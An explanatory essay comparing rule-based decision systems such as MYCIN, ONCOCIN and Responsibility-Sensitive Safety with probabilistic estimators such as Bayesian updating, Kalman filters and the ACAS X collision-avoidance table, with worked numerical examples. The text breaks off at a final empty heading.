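# Rule-based and probabilistic AI systems: the cost of knowledge and the handling of unforeseen cases

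## Two ways to build a decision system

Computer programs set drug doses, warn pilots about other aircraft and decide who qualifies for a state benefit. Many of these programs are rule-based systems, which follow if-then rules that people wrote. Others are probabilistic state estimators, which keep a probability for each possible state of something that no sensor shows directly, such as a disease or another driver's intentions, and revise those probabilities with every observation. The two approaches represent expert knowledge differently, but *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) described both as attempts to improve human decisions by putting that knowledge into a form that a machine can reason with.

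The difference is easy to see in a small task, where a program has to decide whether to stop a factory pump for repair. Nobody can look inside the pump while it runs, so the program relies on a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor, each of which reads either normal or high.

### The pump as a set of rules

An engineer who knows the pump might start with two rules:

- Rule 1: if the temperature is high, stop the pump.
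- Rule 2: if the pressure is normal, keep the pump running.

A separate piece of software, the inference engine, applies the rules. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (Davis and King, 1977) divides such a system into the rules, a database of current facts, and an interpreter, the paper's term for the engine. The engine repeatedly compares the "if" parts of the rules with the facts, selects a rule that matches, and carries out its "then" part. That step may add a new fact, such as "the pump is overheating", which lets another rule match. In CLIPS, a programming language for rule-based systems, the engine puts every matching rule on a list called the agenda and fires the one with the highest priority. The program halts when the agenda is empty, according to the *CLIPS User's Guide*.

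With two readings of two values each, the pump can present only four situations, and it is easy to write them all down.

| Temperature | Pressure | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rule 2 | Keep running |
| High | High | Rule 1 | Stop |
| High | Normal | Rules 1 and 2 | Conflict |
| Normal | High | None | No answer |

Each rule looked sensible on its own, and yet half the table is in trouble.

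When rules match at the same time, the engine needs a policy for choosing between them, and Davis and King listed several. The engine can follow a fixed order, which selects Rule 1 and stops the pump. It can prefer the more specific rule, but that does not help here because each rule tests a single condition. Or it can prefer the rule that mentions the most recently updated fact, but then whether the pump stops depends on which sensor reported last, which the engineer surely never intended. CLIPS offers seven strategies, one of them random. If priority and strategy still leave a tie, the order is arbitrary, and *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of the CLIPS manual, warns programmers not to rely on it.

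In current business software, authors must declare the policy explicitly. Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for writing business decisions as tables of rules, and each table carries a letter for its "hit policy". Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy*, a guide from a company that sells DMN software, describes the options. "Unique" forbids overlap, so the pump table would be invalid as it stands. "Any" allows overlap if all the matching rules agree. Under "First", the software checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match. Camunda cautions that "first" tables are harder to reason about than they look.

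In the fourth row of the pump table no rule matches at all. CLIPS would simply come to a halt, and the pump would go on running because nothing had told it to stop. A DMN table returns a default value if its author specified one and otherwise returns null, an empty result, under the rules of OMG, the consortium behind the standard. A default is the answer that applies when no other rule succeeds. The engineer could add one:

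- Rule 3: if no other rule matches, call a technician.

A default rule closes this gap and any others, including those the engineer never noticed. The engineer who chooses it is therefore judging cases they have not seen. "Call a technician", "stop" and "keep running" would each cover every remaining case, but with very different consequences.

Software can find such faults before a system runs. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982), by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a checker they built for ONCOCIN, a program that advised Stanford physicians on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. The checker made a table like the one above for each group of related rules. In the paper's worked example, the dose of one drug depended on three conditions with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Two combinations had no rule, and another had two rules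 that gave different doses. A default rule also overlapped with an ordinary one, but the checker did not count this as a conflict, since ONCOCIN tried default rules last.

The checker needed only the rules, not patient records, and it found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. But the table doubles in size with every yes-or-no condition, so twenty conditions give more than a million rows. Many rows also describe impossible cases (the example in Suwa and colleagues is a pregnant man), and someone who knows the field has to remove them.

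### The pump as a probability

The second approach starts from what the engineer believes before looking at the sensors. Suppose 1% of pumps are faulty at any given time. Suppose also that each sensor reads high in 90% of faulty pumps and in 5% of healthy ones. Bayes' rule combines these figures into the probability of a fault, given a high reading:

P(fault | high) = P(high | fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(high | fault) × P(fault) + P(high | healthy) × P(healthy)]

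= 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Counting pumps gives the same answer with less algebra. Of 10,000 pumps, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those read high. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of those also read high. So 585 pumps read high, and 90 of them, or about 15%, are faulty. The sensor is fairly good, but healthy pumps are so common that they produce most of the alarms.

If the other sensor also reads high, the program repeats the calculation with 15% as the starting probability. Of the 90 faulty pumps, 81 read high again; of the 495 healthy ones, about 25 do. The probability of a fault is now 81 out of 106, or about 77%. If the second sensor had read normal instead, the probability would have dropped to about 2%. Rule 1 and Rule 2 conflicted when one reading was high and the other normal. Here both readings adjust the same probability, so the program has an answer for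 every combination of normal and high readings.

The engineer may not have records from 10,000 pumps. Henrion and colleagues stressed that a probability can express an expert's degree of belief where data are scarce, and that Bayes' rule then revises it as data arrive. The 1% could be a maintenance statistic or an expert's guess. The arithmetic is the same, but if the 1% is a guess, the accuracy of the answer depends on how good that guess is.

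The program's current probabilities, 77% faulty and 23% healthy, make up its belief state. It stands in for the whole history of past readings and actions, which would be cumbersome to store and consult, as *A Simpler Model*, an online tutorial, points out. It also has to keep up with a world that changes between readings. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the chapter *Beliefs* of *Algorithms for Decision Making*, write the update with two models. A transition model gives the chance that the state has changed since the last look, and an observation model gives the chance of each reading in each state. In symbols, the new belief b′ in a state s′, after an action a and an observation o, is

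b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where T is the transition model, O is the observation model, and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that one healthy pump in a hundred develops a fault each day. Two normal readings on Monday push the probability of a fault down to about 0.01%. By Tuesday morning, before any new reading, it is back at about 1%. Kalman filters, which track continuous quantities such as position, and Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain variables, apply the same logic to larger problems.

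To turn a probability of 77% into a decision, the program needs a threshold, which depends on what mistakes cost. If stopping a healthy pump wastes $5,000, and leaving a faulty one running costs $20,000 more than a timely repair, stopping is the better bet when the probability of a fault, p, satisfies p × 20,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000, or p > 20%. The program therefore leaves the pump running after one high reading (15%) and stops it after two (77%). If a missed fault cost $95,000, the threshold would fall to 5% and a single high reading would be enough, even though the probability of a fault would still be 15%. Henrion and colleagues give the general principle of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is and "expected" means weighted by probability.

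### An untidy border

Estimators contain many parts written by people, including if-then rules such as "If the probability of a fault is above 20%, stop the pump." People also chose to assume that a pump is either healthy or faulty, and that the two readings are independent once the condition of the pump is known. The second assumption allowed the program to count the second reading at full strength. Henrion and colleagues identified these two assumptions (exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and conditionally independent evidence) as the standard simplifications of early diagnostic programs.

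The result in the pump example depends heavily on the second assumption. A closed valve downstream might raise both temperature and pressure in a healthy pump. If half of the healthy pumps with a high temperature also show high pressure, two high readings give a probability of about 25% rather than 77%. To guard against overconfidence, Kochenderfer and colleagues advise designers who do not know their models well to use simpler ones with more spread-out probabilities.

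Their own code contains a smaller example of a rule inside an estimator. If an observation arrives that has zero probability in every state of the model, Bayes' rule cannot update the belief, so the program resets it to make all states equally likely. This reset is a default in the same sense as Rule 3. For the pump, it means a 50% chance of a fault, so with the threshold at 20%, one such reading would stop the machine.

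Rules can also carry weights. Buchanan and Shortliffe, in *Knowledge Engineering* (1984), reproduce a rule from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, that concludes with a strength of .9 that an organism is of a certain type. The number looks like a probability, but MYCIN's designers meant it as a change in belief, and the program kept no record of how common each infection was to begin with. DMN tables can similarly add up scores. In an example from Camunda, a customer with a bad payment history starts at −15, gets 5 points for a reasonable income and 10 more for a good one, and ends at zero, which is enough for acceptance. The table consists entirely of written rules, but adding their scores is a crude way of weighing evidence.

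Learned models, whose parameters an algorithm fits to data, match neither description well. One trained on records of past pumps could take the two readings and return "0.8" without anyone having specified how often pumps fail or what readings a faulty pump tends to produce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also learned models. They compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a user can ask one whether the pump is faulty and how likely its answer is to be right. Both kinds of model can output numbers, as an estimator does, but neither necessarily contains a belief state that an engineer could inspect, meaning an explicit list of the pump's possible states with a probability for each.

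### What counts as an unforeseen case

An unforeseen case is a situation that no rule covers correctly, or one that lies outside the hypotheses, assumptions or data behind a model. If the rule table has no row for a case, the engine finds no match and a default can catch it. A case that matches the wrong rule is harder to catch. Suppose the temperature sensor has failed and reads normal while the pump overheats at normal pressure. Rule 2 matches, the pump keeps running, and nothing in the engine's input indicates a fault. The ONCOCIN checker would have missed this too, because it examined only the conditions that the rules already mentioned. The *Introduction* to the textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues notes that designers who program every response explicitly have to anticipate all the scenarios that the program might meet.

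An estimator's designer need not list every combination of readings, but still has to list the possible states of the world and how each one affects the sensor readings. The pump estimator has no state for "healthy pump, broken thermometer". If the thermometer sticks at high and the program treats each new reading as independent evidence, four readings raise the estimated probability of a fault from 1% to 99.9%. A learned model has the equivalent problem with a pump unlike any in its training records. Henrion and colleagues assumed that models are incomplete, because real situations have unlimited complexity, and thought the skill of modelling lay in working out which omissions would change the decision.

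Some people argue that decisions should follow written rules, because people can read, check and contest the rules. Others argue that a program in an uncertain world should represent its uncertainty and act on it. A third group favours hybrid systems, which use both written rules and probabilistic or learned parts to make decisions. The three groups disagree about five things: how much work it takes to get expert knowledge into the program; whether a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, is predictable; what happens in unforeseen cases; how far to trust a system's stated confidence; and how uncertain cases should be passed to people.

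## The case for written rules

Much of the case for written rules is that people can find and challenge the reason for a decision. When Rule 1 stops the pump, anyone can read that line and question the engineer who wrote it. The engineer can defend the line or correct it without rewriting the others, and needed no records of past pumps to write it. A rule can also forbid an action outright. If no rule applies, the program can withhold an answer, whereas an estimator produces a probability for every case, including those its designer never considered.

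MYCIN, the Stanford program for bacterial infections, applied written rules under uncertainty, often recommending antibiotics before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its rule base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Rule 37, a typical example, has four conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it does not retain a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If all four are met, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of strength of belief.

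The pump's engine started from the sensor readings and looked for rules that matched them. MYCIN worked in the opposite direction, by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found the rules that could settle it, and turned each unknown condition in those rules into a new goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, trace part of a consultation about an organism from a patient's blood:

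1. The goal is the organism's identity. The program asks the physician, who does not have it yet, and then collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity.
2. Rule 9 points to *Neisseria*, but only for spherical organisms. This one is a rod, so the rule fails.
3. Rule 3 could settle the identity if the program knew the organism's category. The category becomes the new goal.
4. Rule 37 could settle the category. Its first three conditions already hold. No rule can establish the fourth, so the program asks the physician whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

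If the physician cannot answer such a question, MYCIN ignores the rule that needed the answer and goes on to the next.

Instead of answering, the physician can type WHY. The program then displays its current goal, which is to determine the category, and Rule 37, with the three conditions that hold listed separately from the one still open. A second WHY moves up a level, to Rule 3 and the goal of identifying the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see the basis for a fact the program is using, one level down. For the fact that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. For the stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

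MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In an exchange that van Melle reproduces, a physician asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The program displays the rule that could have led to that identification and shows that it failed because the organism was not spherical.

To produce these answers, the program recorded every goal and rule it tried and used templates to translate the rules into English. The physician therefore read the same rule that had produced the result. But *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN had no justifications for the rules themselves. A physician could learn that Rule 37 depended on where the patient caught the infection, but would have to ask the rule's author why that mattered.

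### MYCIN against the physicians

In 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported a blinded test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. The task was to choose drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory had identified the cause.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case, using the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a program.

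| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
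| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings out of 80 and on only ten cases. The reported statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed in quality, but not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. A fair reading is that on written cases the program did about as well as specialists at a leading hospital.

The evaluators often disagreed with one another, which may help explain why the winning score was only 65%. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. The treatments actually given also covered every treatable organism, but with more drugs. In eight cases the treating physicians used two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough. The study did not measure what would have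 happened to patients, and Yu and colleagues called for further work in clinics.

### Knowledge before inference

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL, an earlier program for working out chemical structures, held that performance like this comes more from knowledge of the subject than from clever inference. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) attribute the slogan "knowledge is power" to him and say the idea had moved the field's attention from general mechanisms of intelligence to ways of acquiring and representing knowledge. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Feigenbaum also seems to have coined the name "knowledge engineering" for this work.

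MYCIN fits the claim well. Its inference was simple, and van Melle describes running a rule as little more than calling a standard function of the programming language LISP. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were mostly short, and it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms. But it contained more detail about meningitis than most physicians know, and Yu and colleagues listed that first among the reasons for its performance. They also noted that the program always took rare diseases into account. One of the ten patients had tuberculous meningitis, and a subtle clue was that the symptoms had lasted a week before admission. Human prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in that patient.

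A commercial program called R1 gives some further support. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check orders for VAX computers and work out how their roughly 90 components should fit together. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, and Bobrow and colleagues partly blamed conventional programming, which gave the developers no way to state the knowledge explicitly. By 1986 the rule-based R1 was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before, although its upkeep was expensive.

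None of this was a controlled test. Yu and colleagues did not try a better inference engine with the same rules, or the same engine with fewer rules. Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge matters most also does not favour if-then rules in particular, because the probabilities in an estimator can hold an expert's knowledge too. The claim supports writing rules only if experts can state and correct their knowledge most easily in that form.

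### Adding a rule, correcting one, forbidding something

The original MYCIN let users type new rules in near-English. In an example from *Knowledge Engineering*, the user enters four conditions and the conclusion that the organism "is probably a bacteroides", and rates the certainty at 9 out of 10. The program splits "a gram negative rod" into two conditions and prints the whole rule back for the user's approval. It does not ask for patient data. The experts had learned from patients, and the developers consulted published case series and hundreds of hospital records, but a person turned that experience into a rule. People can write such rules even for a disease with too few recorded cases to train a model.

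Correction was meant to be just as local. According to van Melle, people could add, delete or change single rules without drastically affecting the whole system. The project's designers had assumed that an expert could always write a rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules, mostly to decide how strong the new one should be. The team also had to test the whole rule set after changes, so it kept a library of old cases and reran them overnight to see what each change had altered.

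Rules perhaps have their clearest advantage in prohibitions. MYCIN checked each drug against contraindications such as pregnancy, liver disease and age. An estimator like the one for the pump weighs outcomes by their probability and severity, so a large enough expected benefit will outweigh any harm. The rule "Never give this drug to a pregnant patient" allows no such exception. The designer of an estimator can add the same prohibition, but only by adding a written rule.

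In some work, uniformity is the goal. Physicians used ONCOCIN, the cancer program from the previous section, to treat patients under experimental protocols, and researchers could compare the treatments only if physicians applied each one in the same way. Suwa and colleagues describe rules that, for example, set a dose at 75% of the previous one under stated conditions. A physician who adjusted doses by judgement might have helped a patient but spoiled the comparison.

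### A following distance with a proof

The most ambitious modern claim for written rules comes from driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, a driving technology company. Its argument starts from the difficulty of showing that a car is safe by testing it.

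They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Gathering statistical evidence for the safer rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a long clean record can mislead, because a car that causes a fatal accident once in a million hours on average has about a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without one. A proof would avoid this problem, since it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions.

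RSS begins with principles that any driver would recognise, such as "Don't hit the car in front of you", and turns them into mathematics. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each rule pairs a condition, which the car can check at once, with a response that will keep it safe if the condition holds. For two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction, the condition is that the gap d between them satisfies

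d > max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the longest time the rear car might take to start braking. The rear car's maximum acceleration is a, its braking rate is b, and the hardest braking expected of the front car is B. The first two terms after the zero give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming the worst case, in which it accelerates the whole time. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached. The formula subtracts the last term, the distance the front car travels in an emergency stop, because the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

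Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h or 67 mph. Hasuo gives sample values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then:

- Before braking, the rear car covers 30 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 9.1 m and reaches 30.6 m/s.
- Its braking distance is 30.6² ÷ 8 = 117.0 m.
- The front car stops in 30² ÷ 16 = 56.3 m.
- The minimum gap is 9.1 + 117.0 − 56.3, or about 70 m.

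If the front car is doing only 20 m/s, it stops in 25 m and the minimum gap rises to about 101 m.

The proof considers the worst behaviour the assumptions allow from both cars. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula keeps it above zero at both times. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the rules formally and gives one safety theorem for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

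The theorem's guarantee applies only when its assumed response time and braking limits match the actual conditions. With a response time of one second instead of 0.3, the minimum gap at 30 m/s becomes 103 m. With the original response time but a wet road that limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the minimum gap is 109 m. At the original gap of 70 m, the rear car could then hit the stationary car in front at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

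The proof also assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using redundant sensors and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, so RSS still needs data. RSS is meant to ensure that a car following the rules never causes an accident. It cannot prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

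Supporters of the approach see an advantage in stating all these assumptions openly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help set the values, and anyone who finds 0.3 seconds too optimistic can dispute that number. Hasuo adds that after a collision, investigators can ask which driver or vehicle broke the rules and assign liability accordingly.

### Rules in charge of a language model

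Large language models have given some engineers a new reason to want rules. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a rule engine handles security alerts on school and university networks. It sets each alert's severity and chooses the response plan. A language model receives the alert only after that, to explain it and suggest lines of investigation. The model cannot change the severity or the plan, and it has no access to the firewall.

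The designers worry that many people on a campus may share one network address, so blocking the wrong address could cut them all off. They argue that fixed rules are easier than probabilistic decisions to inspect, to reproduce, and to test at the exact values where the outcome changes. The rules also prevent the system from blocking any address on a protected list. The system checks the list when an alert arrives and again just before acting, in case an administrator has added the address in the meantime. Medium-risk cases wait for an administrator's approval.

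In laboratory tests with simulated alerts, the engine gave the intended result in all 30 boundary cases, and a run of 100 events produced no unintended firewall rules. These results show that the software applied its rules correctly. The tests did not assess whether the rules were good or how well the system's alerts matched real attacks.

### The objection of 1986

Bobrow and colleagues built expert systems themselves, which gives weight to their criticism of the usual kind. Such programs hold specialised knowledge about one task, but their rules often do not specify the limits of that knowledge. MYCIN was their example. A rule linking a symptom to a disease contains the link but not the reason for it, so the program cannot work out when the link would fail. If a patient's details satisfy the conditions, the rule applies, even if its author would have seen at once that this patient was different.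 Designing the program to give no answer when no rule matches does not prevent this error, because a rule does match.

The best reply is that authors can also write down the limits, as the same article recommends. It advises developers to work out with the expert where the knowledge stops applying, and to treat this as part of the design. Pride, a program Mittal had helped build for designing the paper-handling parts of copiers, was based on the premise that some knowledge would always be missing. When a design broke a constraint and the program's own suggestions could not fix it, the program asked the engineer for guidance.

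Unlike MYCIN's rules, each ONCOCIN rule specified the drugs and treatments to which it applied. Suwa and colleagues built a checker that used this information to find missing rules. RSS is stricter still, since every rule belongs to a particular driving scenario and its proof lists what has to be true.

These examples show that rules can represent their limits. They are weaker evidence against the claim that rules often fail to do so, since each took deliberate extra work and recorded only limits that somebody had thought of. The checker was also limited because it relied on ONCOCIN's rules being certain, which meant that two rules giving different doses for the same case had to be a mistake. In a program like MYCIN, where several rules may each add some evidence for different organisms, the expert can have intended an overlap.

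## The case for probabilistic state estimation, with aircraft collision avoidance as the example

ONCOCIN's checker and the RSS proof covered only the conditions somebody had thought to write down. Supporters of probabilistic estimators want to automate part of that work. Designers describe how the world behaves and how bad each outcome would be, and a computation derives the action for every combination of circumstances, including those nobody listed. The pump estimator did this on a small scale.

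Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, made this case for the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Engineers had written its rules by hand over many years and had lost track of the reasons for some of them. Nobody could say whether those rules were safe to change, even though they were still readable. Kochenderfer's team proposed that engineers build models instead and let a computer work out the logic. Engineers can check a model of pilots' reaction times against recorded flights, and when air traffic changes, they can update the model and rerun the computation.

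Aviation now has both kinds of system for avoiding collisions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) follows written rules, while its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses probabilities. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots largely the same commands on the same displays as TCAS II, so the two differ mostly in how they track other aircraft and choose a command.

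### Describing the world in probabilities

A model of many uncertain quantities could need an enormous number of probabilities, which a Bayesian network reduces. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Each quantity also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities with arrows to it. In a network for the pump, arrows would run from "fault" to the temperature and pressure readings. Adding "closed valve", with arrows to the same two readings, would stop the program from counting two high readings as independent evidence of a fault. If none of twenty yes-or-no quantities depends directly on more than two others, the designer needs at most 80 probabilities, instead of one for each of just over a million combinations.

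*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers use such networks to simulate encounters between aircraft. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates the changes from moment to moment. The networks link variables such as altitude and speed, because aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. Algorithms learn the probabilities from radar recordings. One model drew on 5.8 million encounters that 180 radars recorded over 90 days, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

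A collision avoidance system also has to work out where the other aircraft is from imperfect measurements, and a common tool for this is the Kalman filter. Suppose that a filter has predicted from an aircraft's earlier movement that it is now 100 m above a reference height, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so the prediction is typically off by about 2 m. A sensor then reads 106 m with a variance of 12, a typical error of about 3.5 m. The filter combines the two:

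- Weight on the measurement: 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25
- New estimate: 100 + 0.25 × (106 − 100) = 101.5 m
- New variance: (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3

The estimate moves only a quarter of the way towards the reading, because the reading has three times the variance of the prediction. The new variance is lower than either of the old ones, since two independent sources are better than one. Before the next reading, the filter predicts again and adds some variance for whatever the aircraft may do in the meantime. (Many trackers also discard a reading that lies too far from the prediction, a test known as a measurement gate.)

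Katz and colleagues explain that the TCAS logic uses a single best estimate, which here would be 101.5 m. ACAS X uses a belief state, a set of possible positions and speeds with a weight on each, so the uncertainty also affects which command it chooses.

### TCAS II: straight lines and a standard pilot

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people and led the United States to require collision avoidance systems on large aircraft. One such system, TCAS II, is now mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It is the last layer of protection in the minute or so before a collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

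TCAS II gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert announces "Traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display, so that the pilots can look for it. A resolution advisory is an avoidance command, such as "Climb, climb", and pilots must follow it at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The commands concern only vertical movement. The program chooses them roughly as follows:

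1. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time until their closest approach. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds.
2. If the time and the projected miss distance are both below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent. Each projection assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. The program picks the direction that gives more vertical separation.
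3. It then picks the gentlest command in that direction that gives enough separation. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, 400 feet is enough. Levelling off would not achieve it but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would, so the program does not ask for 2,500.

If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down.

All these projections extend the aircraft's current movement in a straight line, and they depend heavily on the assumptions about the standard pilot. With 24 seconds left, a level aircraft told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute will end up about 435 feet lower if the pilot reacts in five seconds, but only about 310 feet lower if the pilot takes ten. Many further rules, called heuristics because they are practical guides without a formal derivation, compensate for sensor errors and slow pilots, and determine when to strengthen,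 weaken or reverse a command.

TCAS has a good record. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed its instructions. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the collision rate per flight hour fell nearly a hundredfold. Better air traffic control and training also contributed, but it would be hard to argue from this record that written rules had failed.

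### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter, collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS commanded one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, because an air traffic controller had instructed them to. The other crew obeyed TCAS and also descended.

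In their view, TCAS could still have prevented the collision by reversing its command to the crew that was following it and telling them to climb. Its rules for reversing commands did not allow a reversal in this situation. Engineers later modified the system to handle it.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a disaster in Japan the year before. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 at first followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS command. The 747 missed another Japan Airlines aircraft by a few metres, and the two were carrying 677 people.

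Pilots often do not do what TCAS expects. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a survey of 3,800 pilots, which suggested that crews do not follow about 11% of avoidance commands. It also cites radar data from around 20 large US airports, where crews responded to only 62% of initial commands to climb or descend. Many of the crews that did not respond had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they were safe, since this was the most common reason given in the survey.

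TCAS also issued many unnecessary commands. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of avoidance commands came from encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were intentionally passing 500 feet apart vertically. The rules were also awkward to repair. According to the 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues, a then-recent attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpected effects on other parts.

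### ACAS X: working backwards from the collision

The designers of ACAS X treated the problem as a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a penalty or reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

In the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous command, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The actions are the possible commands, including no command. In the model, the other aircraft can accelerate up or down at random, and the pilot's reaction time varies instead of being exactly five seconds. A near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty.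 Issuing, strengthening, or reversing a command carries a small one.

Dynamic programming finds the action with the lowest expected total penalty in every state by working backwards from the moment of potential collision. In a small example with invented numbers, altitude is divided into levels and the other aircraft stays at level 0. A near-collision occurs if both aircraft are at level 0 when they pass, and carries a penalty of 1,000. A command carries a penalty of 10. Without a command, our aircraft has a 50% chance of staying at its level and a 25% chance each of drifting one level up or down. With a command, it has a 90% chance of moving one level in the commanded direction, and a 10% chance that the pilot does not respond and it drifts as it would without a command.

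One step before the aircraft pass, ours is at level 1, just above the other.

| Command | Chance of a near-collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 250 |
| Climb | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Descend | 90% + 2.5% = 92.5% | 10 + 925 = 935 |

The best action is to climb, so level 1 with one step to go has an expected cost of 35. At level 2 the cost is zero, because even a downward drift leaves the aircraft at level 1 when the two aircraft pass.

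The computation can now go back another step. At level 2 with two steps to go, doing nothing has a 25% chance of leading to the state that costs 35, so it costs 8.75. A command to climb costs 10 plus a 10% chance of the same drift, or about 10.9, so the program issues no command yet. At level 1 with two steps to go, a command to climb costs about 13 and doing nothing costs 32.5, so the program issues the command. The boundary between waiting and commanding a climb follows from the costs and probabilities rather than from a handwritten rule, and would move if either changed.

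The real problem is much larger. It had up to 10 million states in 2012, and its possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe. Dynamic programming doesn't have to list these trajectories, because each step needs only the costs from the step after it. The 2012 paper by Kochenderfer and colleagues reports that the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result was a table of about 300 megabytes.

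Some of the table's advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. Unlike TCAS, the table sometimes delays its command when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart. The delay can be best because it allows time for it to become clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. An early command might send an aircraft the wrong way and then have to be reversed.

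### From the table to a command

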